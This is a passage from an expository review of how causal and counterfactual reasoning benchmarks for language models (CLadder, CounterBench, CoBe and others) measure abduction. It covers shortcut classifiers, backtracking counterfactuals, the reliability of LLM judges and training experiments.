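Most formal benchmarks of causal reasoning label each question with a level of Pearl's ladder and have no hidden and revealed versions. The best known is CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023 to generate yes/no questions and compute the answers. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues count more than 20 other evaluations that have used CLadder data and find that recent models often get over 90% of the questions right. How well such a score measures abduction depends on what the Level 3 questions require and whether a shortcut answers them.

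To make a question, the generator picks a causal graph of true-or-false variables, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types. It computes the answer and then uses a template to turn the problem into a short story. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes this as a closed test, because the prompt supplies the graph and all the numbers.

### What CLadder's Level 3 questions require

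*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) lists four of the ten types at Level 3. One type, the deterministic counterfactual, uses rules instead of probabilities. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which a room is dark if a man blows out a candle and the candle has wax. The question states that the candle has wax and asks whether the room would be dark if he had not blown it out. The rule needs both conditions, so the answer is no whether or not the candle has wax, and the solver has no hidden facts to infer.

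The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) compares how treated people fared with how they would have fared untreated. If Y₁ and Y₀ are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment,

ETT = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1).

The second term belongs to Level 3 because it concerns how people who took the treatment would have fared without it. Suppose a question gives these numbers about a drug and states that illness severity is the only factor affecting both who takes the drug and who recovers.

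| Illness | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Share of treated patients | Share of untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 70% | 20% | 80% |
| Severe | 40% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Among the treated, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% recovered. Without the drug, they would have recovered at the same rate as untreated patients with equally severe illness, which gives 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) is 18 percentage points, so the drug helped the people who took it. Comparing the two groups directly would wrongly make the drug look harmful, because 60% of the untreated patients recovered.

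As in the resistance example, the treatment a patient got is evidence about the patient. If half of all patients take this drug, learning that someone took it raises the chance that they are severely ill from 50% to 80%. But the question includes the 80%, so the solver only has to put it in the right place in the formula. If the graph has no common cause of treatment and recovery, the formula shrinks to P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0), and the solver only has to compare two given numbers.

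The other two types split an effect into a part that goes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) works through a question about a husband and wife who may each set an alarm. The alarm rings 8% of the time if neither sets it, 54% if only the wife does, 41% if only the husband does and 86% if both do. The wife sets it 74% of the time when the husband doesn't and 24% when he does.

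The natural direct effect is the change in the chance of ringing if he sets the alarm but she behaves as she would have if he hadn't. It equals 0.26 × (41 − 8) + 0.74 × (86 − 54), or about 32 points. The natural indirect effect is the change due to her response alone. If we keep his alarm set and let her behaviour change, she sets hers 50 points less often, so the chance of ringing falls by 0.5 × (86 − 41), or 22.5 points.

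No experiment can observe the combination that defines the direct effect, because he can't set the alarm and also have her react as she would have if he hadn't. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) explains that a standard formula gives both the direct and indirect effects from ordinary data under one set of assumptions, while under a weaker set the data give only upper and lower bounds. When the formula applies, the solver needs no information about any particular couple.

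Xu and colleagues turned 8,305 CLadder questions, covering all but two types, into short Python programs that compute the answers from the information given. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, likewise note that CLadder's reference answers use observational probabilities, with no do-notation remaining.

They also found that small models often choose the right formula. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave one equivalent to the reference 90% of the time, but it answered only 55.7% of Clarke and colleagues' yes/no questions correctly. The two tests used different prompts, but the difference suggests that many of small models' errors are in the arithmetic.

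### How far shortcuts explain the scores

Clarke and colleagues used the public generator to make 9,866 new questions, so that models could not have memorised the answers. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on surface features of each question. These included the question's length, phrases such as "more likely", some of the printed probabilities, and whether the first probability was larger than the second. The classifier had no representation of the causal graph, yet it got 86.8% right overall.

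The table compares it with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, answering with and without extended reasoning.

| Question type | Random forest (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.5 with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
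| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

The classifier does well because of how the generator builds questions. In questions about an average treatment effect, the first two probabilities are often the outcome rates without and with the treatment. Comparing them, and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease, gives the right answer nearly every time, even if the question lists five more probabilities. The same comparison works for ETT questions. Collider-bias questions ask whether one cause affects another when both influence a third variable. The correct answer is always that it doesn't, so the solver only has to check whether the question contains a "not".

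In the easy version of CLadder, the generator gives causes the same direction of effect across all 37 stories with real words. The hard version systematically reverses those directions. A model that has learned this pattern can often answer from the story without using the probabilities.

Language models can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on published CLadder questions and tested them on the new ones. The models scored between 52% and 64% before this training. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. Size made little difference to how fast they improved, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were picking up surface patterns. CLadder data has been public since 2023, with many copies online, so newer commercial models may have trained on it, but Clarke and colleagues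 can't confirm this because the companies don't publish their training data.

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether models use the information that a formal solution needs. Deleting the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They infer that the models weren't doing formal causal reasoning, but the rest of the question often reveals the graph. The alarm question mentions "the mediation effect through wife" and includes the probability that she sets the alarm given each choice he makes. A competent statistician could reconstruct the missing graph from that.

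Deleting the probabilities is a stronger test. When Clarke and colleagues removed the first one, the second one or all of them, accuracy fell but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Sensible guessing may explain part of this. If a question still says that 86% of treated patients recover, the missing rate for untreated patients is probably lower. Deterministic counterfactuals and collider-bias questions also don't depend on probabilities, but they make up only 14% of the set, so perfect scores on both would lift overall accuracy only 7 points above chance. With all the probabilities removed, the models probably relied on the story or the wording for the rest.

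A third experiment removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from questions about simple overall probabilities. GPT-5.2 got one of these questions right in all 100 attempts, but almost never after Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, its accuracy was 8%, and deleting any one of several tokens raised it to almost 100%. Such words should not affect the calculation. But GPT-5.2 gets 99.1% of these questions right with extended reasoning and 74.9% without it, so the problem may mostly affect quick answers.

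The results by question type suggest that GPT-5.5 doesn't rely only on shortcuts. It gains 13 points when it reasons at length, and its training data is the same in both conditions, so the gain probably comes from doing the calculation. On ETT questions it scores 88.6%, about 10 points less than the simple comparison would earn. It gets 94.0% of deterministic counterfactuals right, while the random forest scores at chance. These results are good reasons to think that GPT-5.5 can apply a stated rule or formula, but they are no evidence that it can do abduction, which the candle question doesn't require.

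### Why earlier checks found so little wrong

Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns in CLadder's stories with nonsense words, and performance hardly changed. Clarke and colleagues got the same result for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which scored between 94% and 96% on every published version, including those with nonsense words or stories that defy common sense. This rules out a model that answers using facts about smoking and cancer from its training data. But a model that compares the first two percentages would pass the same check, because the percentages are still there.

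In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) checked 19 benchmarks for shortcuts by training simple classifiers to predict the answers from single words, pairs of words and measures of readability. For nine of the benchmarks, the predictions were noticeably better than chance. Clarke and colleagues read these results as placing CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. But CLadder's main shortcut is to check whether one number is larger than another, which a classifier that only counts words can't do.

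Yu and Zhou appear to contradict the nonsense-word result. They replaced the variable names in CLadder questions with placeholders such as X₁ but kept the numbers and the graph. Five small models lost an average of 7.6 points at Level 2 and 2.7 at Level 3, but nothing at Level 1. The losses were largest on average-treatment-effect questions and on topics such as vaccines and smoking, where a model may have learned the answer in training. Nine open models with at least 70 billion parameters lost 6.7 points at Level 2.

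Replacing names with placeholders barely changed accuracy on CLadder's nonsense-word questions. Yu and Zhou take this to confirm that familiar names had been helping the models. The models were also close to chance on those questions, so they had little accuracy to lose. The small models had little to lose at Level 3 either, where they averaged 56.0% with the original names.

Some of the loss may come from the replacement procedure. In one question, "drinking" is a variable name but "drink" is not, so the text gives probabilities for people who "drink coffee" and then asks about "X₂ coffee". The method suits CLadder better than CRASS, whose questions are in ordinary language. The nine larger models lost 29.6 points on CRASS, but that doesn't show a lack of causal reasoning, because nobody can work out what happens to a dropped glass if the word "glass" is missing.

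Caliper's main results come from models that had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model Yu and Zhou tested, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder. So it is probably the models that can't do the calculation that rely most on names, while the reasoning models that now score above 90% rely on them less.

Changing the numbers is a more direct test of the main shortcut. Xu and colleagues appended a sentence to CLadder questions that replaced one of the stated probabilities, such as "Suppose the probability of the alarm ringing is 46% instead". Accuracy fell by about 20%, even for the best model in each of the three families they tested. A model that compares the original numbers would make this kind of mistake, but so would one that follows the right formula and forgets the update. The models were told to answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not write out the steps. In the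 worked alarm example, raising the 8% to 25% lowers the direct effect from 32 to 28 points but leaves the answer as yes.

### CounterBench and its prompting method

Chen and colleagues built CounterBench, a set of 1,200 yes/no questions, to test counterfactual reasoning with formal rules alone. Each question describes five to nine events with invented names and says which events cause which. Half the answers are yes. The five question types change one event, change several at once, chain one supposition onto another, add an observed condition, or include a common cause of the changed event and the outcome.

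Here is one of their questions, with letters in place of the names. A causes B, C and D. The absence of D causes E, E causes F, and either F or D causes G. G causes H, which causes Y. Would Y occur without A and B? The answer is yes, because without A there is no D, so E occurs, followed by F, G, H and Y.

Two doctoral students got 97.75% right on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours. Most of the ten language models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored about 50%. The best, Gemini-1.5-flash, scored 68.0%. Three models gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types.

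Chen and colleagues then wrote a prompt called CoIn, which has the model extract the causal relations, perform abduction, apply the change, work forward one event at a time, and finally recompute each value as a check. With CoIn, GPT-4o rose from 52.8% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 from 51.9% to 91.8%. With an earlier prompt by Jin and colleagues, which asks for the graph, the type of question and a formula, the two models scored 75.8% and 74.2%.

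The gain is large, but it is little evidence of abduction. The question about A and B mentions no observed event, so the solver only has to work forward. Vashishtha and colleagues criticize earlier tests for supplying everything and so reducing to interventions, and that criticism therefore applies to this question. Chen and colleagues' definition of the type with an observed condition has the same problem. They write it as Y_x given Z_x = z, which puts the observation in the changed world, so it equals the Level 2 quantity P(Y | do(x), z).

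The abduction stage in CoIn's printed prompt instructs the model to collect the stated values without inferring others from the rules. A worked example in the prompt breaks this instruction by inferring an unstated cause from an observed effect. That effect is impossible under the example's own rules, because its required cause also triggers the event that blocks it. Most of CoIn's benefit probably comes from making models write out each forward step, since Chen and colleagues found that 86% of errors under the earlier prompt were mistakes in working through the steps.

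Questions with a common cause come closest to requiring abduction. Suppose V causes X, and W occurs if V occurs without X. If we ask whether W would have occurred "if not X instead of X", the wording implies that X occurred, so V must have occurred too, and the answer is yes. CoIn helped least on this type. GPT-4o got 76.5% of these questions right, compared with 100% of those that change a single event, and DeepSeek-V3 got 83.0% compared with 99.6%. We would expect this pattern if inferring an unstated cause were the difficult part, though other features of these questions could also make them harder.

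Clarke and colleagues later tested newer models on CounterBench with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. The scores are hard to interpret, because both models got over 93% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right and the much older GPT-4o reached 89.4% with CoIn. The two models are therefore unlikely to have scored low because they can't follow deterministic rules, and the prompt may be part of the reason.

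The random forest scored 79.1% on the same questions, so CounterBench probably has shortcuts of its own. For example, if every rule requires all of its causes to be present, removing X stops everything that depends on it, including Y, so the answer is always no. Only a rule with "or" or "not" can make the answer yes. A classifier could therefore do well by looking for "or", one of the words that Clarke and colleagues' features record.

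### What a Level 3 label guarantees

Researchers disagree about which level some types of causal question belong to. Clarke and colleagues put ETT at Level 2, while Yu and Zhou put it at Level 3. They also classify collider bias differently, as well as "explaining away", in which evidence for one cause of an event makes another less likely. A model's Level 3 score on CLadder can therefore change with the classification used, even if its answers stay the same.

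CLadder's format also limits which counterfactuals it can include. In the drug example, we could ask how likely a patient who took the drug and recovered would have been to recover without it. Like the question about the gardener's plant, this one uses an observed outcome. The printed probabilities only narrow the answer to between 21% and 63%, depending on how many patients the drug harms. To get one answer, the question would have to supply the equations or an assumption such as monotonicity. Because the generator prints only probabilities and each question must have a definite answer, it has to choose Level 3 quantities that a formula can compute from those probabilities. This leaves out many of the questions that need abduction from an outcome.

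A question correctly labeled Level 3 asks for a quantity that refers to a hypothetical world in a way Level 2 notation can't generally express. The solver may still not need to infer anything from what happened, and the numbers in the question may not affect the answer. The control suggested for the program questions, which varies only the observed outcome, can't be applied to the candle question or the ETT question because neither contains an observed outcome.

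## Counterfactual changes to ordinary stories, and what must stay fixed

The candle and treatment questions don't include an observed outcome, but most ordinary stories do. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, pairs each of 2,377 short texts with a request to rewrite it as if one thing had been different.

In one text, rain leaves a field too wet for Timmy's soccer practice, so practice is cancelled. A model is asked to rewrite the text as if Timmy had been scheduled for badminton. A good answer keeps the rain but lets practice go ahead, because badminton courts are indoors.

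A rewritten text fails if it contains any of five errors:

- It changes an event that is not downstream of the altered one (that is, not one of its effects).
- It leaves an effect of the altered event as it was.
- It uses the wrong connecting word, such as "due to" where the sense now needs "despite".
- It moves a quantity in the wrong direction.
- It changes a background fact that the text implies but doesn't state.

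Each model answered three phrasings of every request, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers. Among leading models in April 2026, GPT-5.4-Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 itself 52.4%. The reported margins of about two points either way are too wide to rank them. Gemma-27B, a much smaller open model, passed 48.5%, and four other open models passed between 34% and 44%.

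The most common error was changing events that are not downstream of the counterfactual change. In one text, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a rare comet. When asked to suppose that he had played classical music, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the sky to clear. Music doesn't affect clouds, so the sky should have stayed cloudy.

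### "Did not shoot" and "had not shot"

Gemini's answer would suit a different question, about what the sky was probably like on a night when Vance did play music. English marks this difference with verb forms. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate it with the Oswald and Kennedy pair, which they trace to Ernest Adams (1970). In their version, the text says that Oswald shot Kennedy, Kennedy died, and Oswald likely acted alone.

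"If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional, whose premise the speaker treats as possibly true. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived" is a subjunctive conditional, whose speaker accepts that Oswald fired. The two sentences keep different facts:

| Fact in the text | "If Oswald did not shoot…" | "If Oswald had not shot…" |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy died | Stays | Changes: he lives |
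| Nobody else fired | Changes: someone else fired | Stays |

In Pearl's notation, the indicative question is the Level 1 quantity P(T | A = 0, B = 0), where T is the text, A = 0 means Oswald did not shoot and B = 0 means Kennedy died. The subjunctive question is P(T_{A=0} | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0), where C = 0 means nobody else fired. It belongs to Level 3 because the condition A = 1 contradicts the supposition A = 0. Conditioning on C = 0 treats it as certain, although according to the text Oswald only "likely" acted alone.

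Models also confuse the two readings in formal questions. *FLEx* (2026) reproduces a CounterBench question in which Blorn causes Fizo, either of them causes Plim, and Plim leads to Jext through a chain of events. Given that Plim occurred, would Jext occur "if not Fizo instead of Fizo"? A language model reasoned that if Plim occurred without Fizo, Blorn must have occurred, much as people infer a second gunman. It then found that this contradicted the premise, since Blorn causes Fizo, and eventually answered no. The right answer is yes, because Blorn still causes Plim if something prevents Fizo.

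### Which levels the test separates

Raghavan and colleagues contrast Level 3 with Level 1. Few of their texts would show whether a model can do more than Level 2.

The facts that must stay fixed are the ones that the altered event doesn't affect. Taking them as given reduces the counterfactual to a Level 2 question, as with the symptom in the resistance example. We could ask what the sky will be like if Vance turns on the radio, given that it is cloudy, and the answer would be the same as for the counterfactual. A model that changes the sky to clear makes a mistake like that of the children who forgot which shelf the sweets were on. But the text mentions the clouds, so the model doesn't have to infer them.

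Predicting changes to downstream events could require abduction, but the scoring is too loose to test for it. One text describes a film that earns $150 million on its opening weekend after the studio releases it only in cinemas. The question is how much the film would have earned if the studio had also streamed it from the same day. The answer depends on how popular the film was, and the $150 million is evidence of that. But any figure below $150 million passes, so a model can pass by applying the general rule that people buy fewer tickets when they can watch at home.

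The remaining items concern implied background facts. In the printed example, Sato walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 AM, with the sun in her face and the Manhattan skyline behind her. Had it been 6 PM, the sun would have been behind her too, but Llama3-8B left it in front. Even this item doesn't require abduction, because anyone who knew only that Sato was walking east at 6 PM could work out where the sun was. The large commercial models made fewer errors of this type than the open ones, and Raghavan and colleagues suggest that the commercial models better understand the unstated parts of a situation.

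A text requires abduction if the reader has to use an outcome as evidence of something unstated. Suppose Ana walks to work without an umbrella and arrives soaked. If she had left her car window open at home, the seats would have got wet, because her soaked clothes show that it rained. Adding a second version of the text that mentions the rain would make a hidden-revealed pair.

### The steel that did not fracture

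In another text, a very high carbon content made some steel brittle, so the alloy fractured when it was forged under high pressure. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to suppose that the alloy had not fractured. It wrote that the carbon content was within optimal limits, so the steel was ductile and the alloy survived. This answer failed because it changed the carbon content, which comes before the fracture. In the reference answer, the carbon content is still high and the steel is still brittle, but the alloy does not fracture.

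Pearl's method gives the reference answer. Carbon affects brittleness, and brittleness affects whether the alloy fractures. The action step replaces the last equation with "no fracture" and keeps the others. Nothing else in the story depends on the fracture, so the prediction step changes nothing further, and the answer is the original story with its last event reversed. The item therefore tests only whether a model leaves the causes unchanged.

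Claude kept the causal laws instead. If brittle steel fractures and high carbon makes steel brittle, an alloy that survived must have had less carbon. Changing the causes of the altered event in this way is called backtracking.

Alloys that survive forging usually have a normal carbon content, so a model that relied only on association would also have lowered the carbon. The item therefore can't distinguish that model from one that backtracks deliberately. Vance's clouds are a clearer error, because they did not cause his silence in the car.

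### Is backtracking a mistake?

The usual argument for holding the past fixed comes from Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), which borrows an example about two friends. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

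Lewis thinks either conclusion can be right, depending on context. Counterfactuals are vague, and we normally resolve the vagueness by holding the past fixed, so that Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks. The reference answer about the steel also holds the past fixed, so the brittle alloy somehow fails to fracture. Someone who offers a backtracking argument can shift the conversation to the other reading, but it soon shifts back. The phrase "would have to have been" is a sign of backtracking, and it doesn't appear in the request about the steel.

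Holding the past fixed still allows some changes just before the altered event. Lewis points out that a match lying a foot from the striking surface can't be struck at noon unless it starts moving a little earlier. Similarly, a rewritten story could have the press ease off just before the alloy would have fractured. That rewrite would probably pass, because the list of facts to keep mentions only the carbon and the brittle structure.

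Pearl's method rules out backtracking because the action step cuts the altered event off from its causes. The nearest-world semantics does not rule it out by itself. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that an event's causes may also differ in the nearest world where the event differs, but proves that this can't happen in the structures that correspond most closely to causal models.

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) formally define backtracking in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. They start from the point that in a deterministic world, an event could have been different only if the laws had been broken or the starting conditions had been different. Pearl's interventions change the laws, while backtracking keeps them and changes the hidden variables.

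Their example has three equations: X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the hidden variables are U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3?

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention sets Y to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| U_Y rises from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| U_X rises from 1 to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| U_X and U_Y both rise to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

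The intervention has one answer, but backtracking has infinitely many, since any U_X and U_Y that add up to 3 will work. To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution, P_B(U* | U), over alternative hidden values U* given the actual values U. Normally, alternatives closer to the actual values are more likely. If U_X and U_Y are equally easy to change, the most likely case is the last row of the table. If U_X is much harder to change, the answer approaches Z = 3.

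We infer the actual hidden values from the evidence, and the alternative hidden values from the evidence and the supposition together. We then discard the actual values and run the unaltered equations with the alternative ones. This involves more abduction than Pearl's procedure, because the supposition also serves as evidence about hidden variables. Claude's answer about the steel fits this pattern. Claude reasoned from an effect back to its cause and failed, while the reference answer involves no such inference.

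Backtracking becomes association if the alternative hidden values are independent of the actual ones. The answer is then the Level 1 probability P(y | x), whatever happened in the actual case. So a model can backtrack badly by changing more than it needs to.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the two readings suit different tasks. An engineer who wants to know why an alloy broke might well ask what would have been different if it had survived. Claude's answer would help the engineer, while the reference answer would not.

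Backtracking is harder to defend when the question is about a decision. In another text, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation. Asked to suppose that the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead, Claude wrote that the bone was intact and that physiotherapy was the right treatment. People usually ask about a different decision to learn its consequences, and here the staff would probably be alarmed that a fracture was going untreated. Claude's version has no fracture, so recommending physiotherapy is no longer a mistake. Raghavan and colleagues describe the item as a case study for teaching staff to report such mistakes, but the request doesn't mention this purpose, which would have made the intended reading clear.

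### What people do

Experiments on people support both readings. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado used devices with the structure of a firing squad. Component A makes B and C operate, and either B or C is enough to make D operate. All four are operating, and the question is whether D would have operated if B had not. If we hold the past fixed, A and C still operate, so D does too. If we backtrack from B to its cause, A can't have operated, so neither C nor D did.

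In one earlier study, about 80% of people said that D would still have occurred, while in another almost everyone said that it would not. People backtracked less when the question described B as having "failed" than when it described B as having "not operated".

Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions also mattered, and tested 320 people on several versions of the device. Of the 160 who answered about A first, 36 consistently backtracked and 42 consistently held the past fixed. Of the 160 who answered about D first, 15 consistently backtracked and 68 consistently held the past fixed. The rest gave mixed answers.

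A model rewriting the steel story is in a similar position to the people who started with A. The carbon is mentioned in the first sentence, so the model has to write about the cause before it gets to the fracture. This may make backtracking more likely, and one could check by moving the mention of carbon to the end of the text.

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to the same data in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*. The best one assumes that people always backtrack, but often to a cause that the story doesn't mention. For example, they may suppose that a marksman ignored the order, so none of the other stated events has to change. It also assumes that people often carry their earlier answers over to later questions. This model predicted held-out answers better than a version of Pearl's account with the same carry-over assumption, but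 all the data came from one kind of abstract device.

On this view, "failed" suggests a fault inside the component, so people don't need to change A. Similarly, if Claude had been asked to suppose that something had prevented the alloy from fracturing, it might have left the carbon unchanged.

The benchmark's own explanations sometimes backtrack to an unstated cause. In one text, Alonso is bad at backgammon but wins because he rolls good dice. Asked to suppose that he had been good and lost, Claude gave him bad dice and failed the item. According to the explanation, Alonso could have lost for some unseen reason, such as a brilliant opponent. But the actual opponent lost to a bad player, so making that opponent brilliant would probably change an implied background fact, which is the fifth error on the list.

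Raghavan's team counts altered causes and altered unrelated events as the same error, which is the most common one. Counting them separately would show how much of it is backtracking and how much is changing unrelated events, as Gemini did with the clouds.

### Who marks the rewritten stories

Raghavan and colleagues conclude that the models lack the ability, rather than misread the requests, because three phrasings produced similar scores. But all three describe the change with "had", and none says that an outside intervention caused it, so a model that backtracks on one would probably backtrack on the others. One of the printed requests isn't a conditional, since it only says to edit a text so that it reflects plentiful parking.

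As another check, they had three expert raters judge 100 of one model's answers. The judge agreed with the majority of the raters on 77 of them. The raters passed 95.8% of the answers that the judge passed, but the judge passed only 68.7% of the answers that the raters passed. These rates imply that the raters passed 67 answers and the judge passed 48.

The judge is therefore strict. The raters passed about 40% of the answers that it failed. If the same were true of GPT-5.4-Pro's answers, its score would rise from 55.7% to about 71%. This is a rough estimate, because the sample came from one model and one phrasing. Raghavan's team attributes the disagreements partly to gaps in the raters' specialist knowledge, for example about chemical reactions, and partly to their leniency about grammar and ambiguity.

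The raters were also unanimous on only 65 answers. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50. The judge's kappa with the majority was 0.55, which the team presents as better than the agreement among humans. But a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion. The judge's kappas with the individual raters were 0.42, 0.57 and 0.39, while those between pairs of raters were 0.51, 0.42 and 0.64.

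This check can't settle the dispute over backtracking, because the raters' instructions ruled backtracking out. The raters were told that an external intervention makes the change, and were given an example in which clouding the sky so that a hawk misses its prey, leaving food for a wolf, counts as wrong. The models were not given these instructions. The agreement shows that the judge applies the rules roughly as instructed people do, but it is no evidence that ordinary readers share those rules.

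Claude judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because Claude finished last of the three commercial models and marked answers against a list of facts that should or should not change.

Wang and colleagues do not use such a list. Half of their score checks the causal links that GPT-5.4 extracts from an answer. Claude's answer about the steel would do well on that half, since it links low carbon to ductile steel and ductile steel to survival. It could lose marks for lowering the carbon only on the other half, which is graded on points such as faithfulness to the premise.

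This avoids marking a model down for a legitimate reading, but Wang and colleagues warn that the links can be coherent and still be false. Human checkers accepted between 88.7% and 92.3% of the extracted links. The judge was less reliable on the graded half, where its ranking of answers correlated at 0.73 with the human ranking, compared with 0.89 between humans. The winning model, GPT-5.5, comes from the same company as the judge, so favouritism is a greater worry here than in the test that Claude marked.

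## Whether training teaches models to infer the hidden state

Besides testing existing models, researchers have trained models on counterfactual questions, and the scores usually rise. But a higher score on hidden versions could mean that a model has become better at inferring hidden values, or only that it makes fewer calculation mistakes.

### A small transformer that reuses the noise

The cleanest setting involves no language. In *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) train small models from scratch on a numerical version of the gardener's question. Most are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

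Each problem lists up to 50 pairs (x, y) that follow the rule y = βx + u. The slope β is the same for every pair in the problem, but each pair has its own noise value u. The problem then gives a number z, which identifies one of the pairs, and a new value x′. The model is not given the slope or the noise, and must predict what y would have been for pair z if x had been x′.

In the gardener example, the model sees the doses and growth of 50 plants and must predict how much plant 7 would have grown with two doses. It needs the data from all the plants to estimate the effect of a dose, and plant 7's own dose and growth to infer how good its spot is. The right answer is y_z + β(x′ − x_z), the same formula that gave 7 centimetres for the original plant.

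Their Lemma 1 extends this shortcut to other rules. Suppose y = T(f(x), u), where T combines the effect of x with the noise. If different noise values always give different results for the same x, we can run T backwards to get u from x and y, which they write as u = T⁻¹(f(x), y). Substituting this into the rule gives

y′ = T(f(x′), T⁻¹(f(x), y)).

The right-hand side no longer contains the noise, so a model only has to learn a function of the numbers it is given. For the plant, T is addition and T⁻¹ is subtraction. If the rule is y = βxu, then u = y/(βx) and the answer is yx′/x, which doesn't depend on the slope β.

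The lemma covers only the easiest kind of abduction, where one observation fixes the hidden variable exactly. The program x·r mod 6 does not meet this condition, because r = 2, 5 and 8 all give 2 when x = 4. Miller and colleagues call counterfactuals "ill-defined" in such cases, although Pearl's procedure still gives each possible answer a probability.

To find out how the models solve the task, Miller and colleagues removed parts of them. A transformer alternates between attention, which copies information from earlier positions in the input, and a small network that processes each position separately. Without attention, seeing more pairs never reduced the error, but models with attention alone did improve. When the total number of attention heads (the units that do the copying) was fixed at eight, spreading them over more layers reduced the error, and a single layer of eight did no better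 with 50 pairs than with one. This makes sense if the model must find pair z before combining its values with the slope.

None of this isolates abduction. A model without attention can't see the earlier pairs, so it can't estimate the slope either.

The size of the errors is also a problem. The right answers have a variance of 169, which is the average squared error of a model that always predicts their mean. But within one problem, the noise values have a variance of only 1, so a model that worked out the slope and the average noise but ignored z would have an error of about 1. Over 99% of the possible improvement is therefore available without inferring the noise of the chosen pair.

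Miller and colleagues describe the full transformer's error on the linear task as near optimal, which would mean it uses the pair, but they don't compare it with a model that ignores z. For the rule y = βxu, the published figures allow a rough comparison. After rescaling, the full transformer's error was 0.044. A predictor that used the slope and the average noise but ignored z would have an error of about 0.046, and the exact formula yx′/x has no error. On this rule, the transformer may not have been inferring the noise at all.

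A simple check would be to change only z. On the linear task, the correct answer then changes by exactly the difference between the two pairs' noise values, so a model that ignores z would be easy to spot.

### Imitating solutions and being rewarded for answers

Vashishtha and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the hidden versions of their program questions. All the training programs came from the simplest family, if_else. They used the other families and the word problems to test whether the training carried over.

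They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked examples. Here, a stronger reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote the examples by solving 5,500 questions, with up to eight attempts at each. In reinforcement learning, the model isn't given solutions. It writes 24 of its own for each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of solution that earned a reward more likely. The reward was the exact-match score, so a partly correct list of outputs earned nothing.

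The table gives exact-match percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the teacher's own scores for comparison.

| Programs | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if_else (trained on) | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| if_else-long | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 77.9 |
| multi_r (three hidden numbers) | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 | 47.9 |
| while | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 63.1 |

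Reinforcement learning and supervised training both worked on the problem family used in training. Reinforcement learning generalized better to other families, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched the untrained 72-billion-parameter one on `multi_r` and `while`. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on the word problems at all three model sizes, with larger gains for larger models, while supervised training did not help. This is the paper's most impressive result, because the training contained no word problems.

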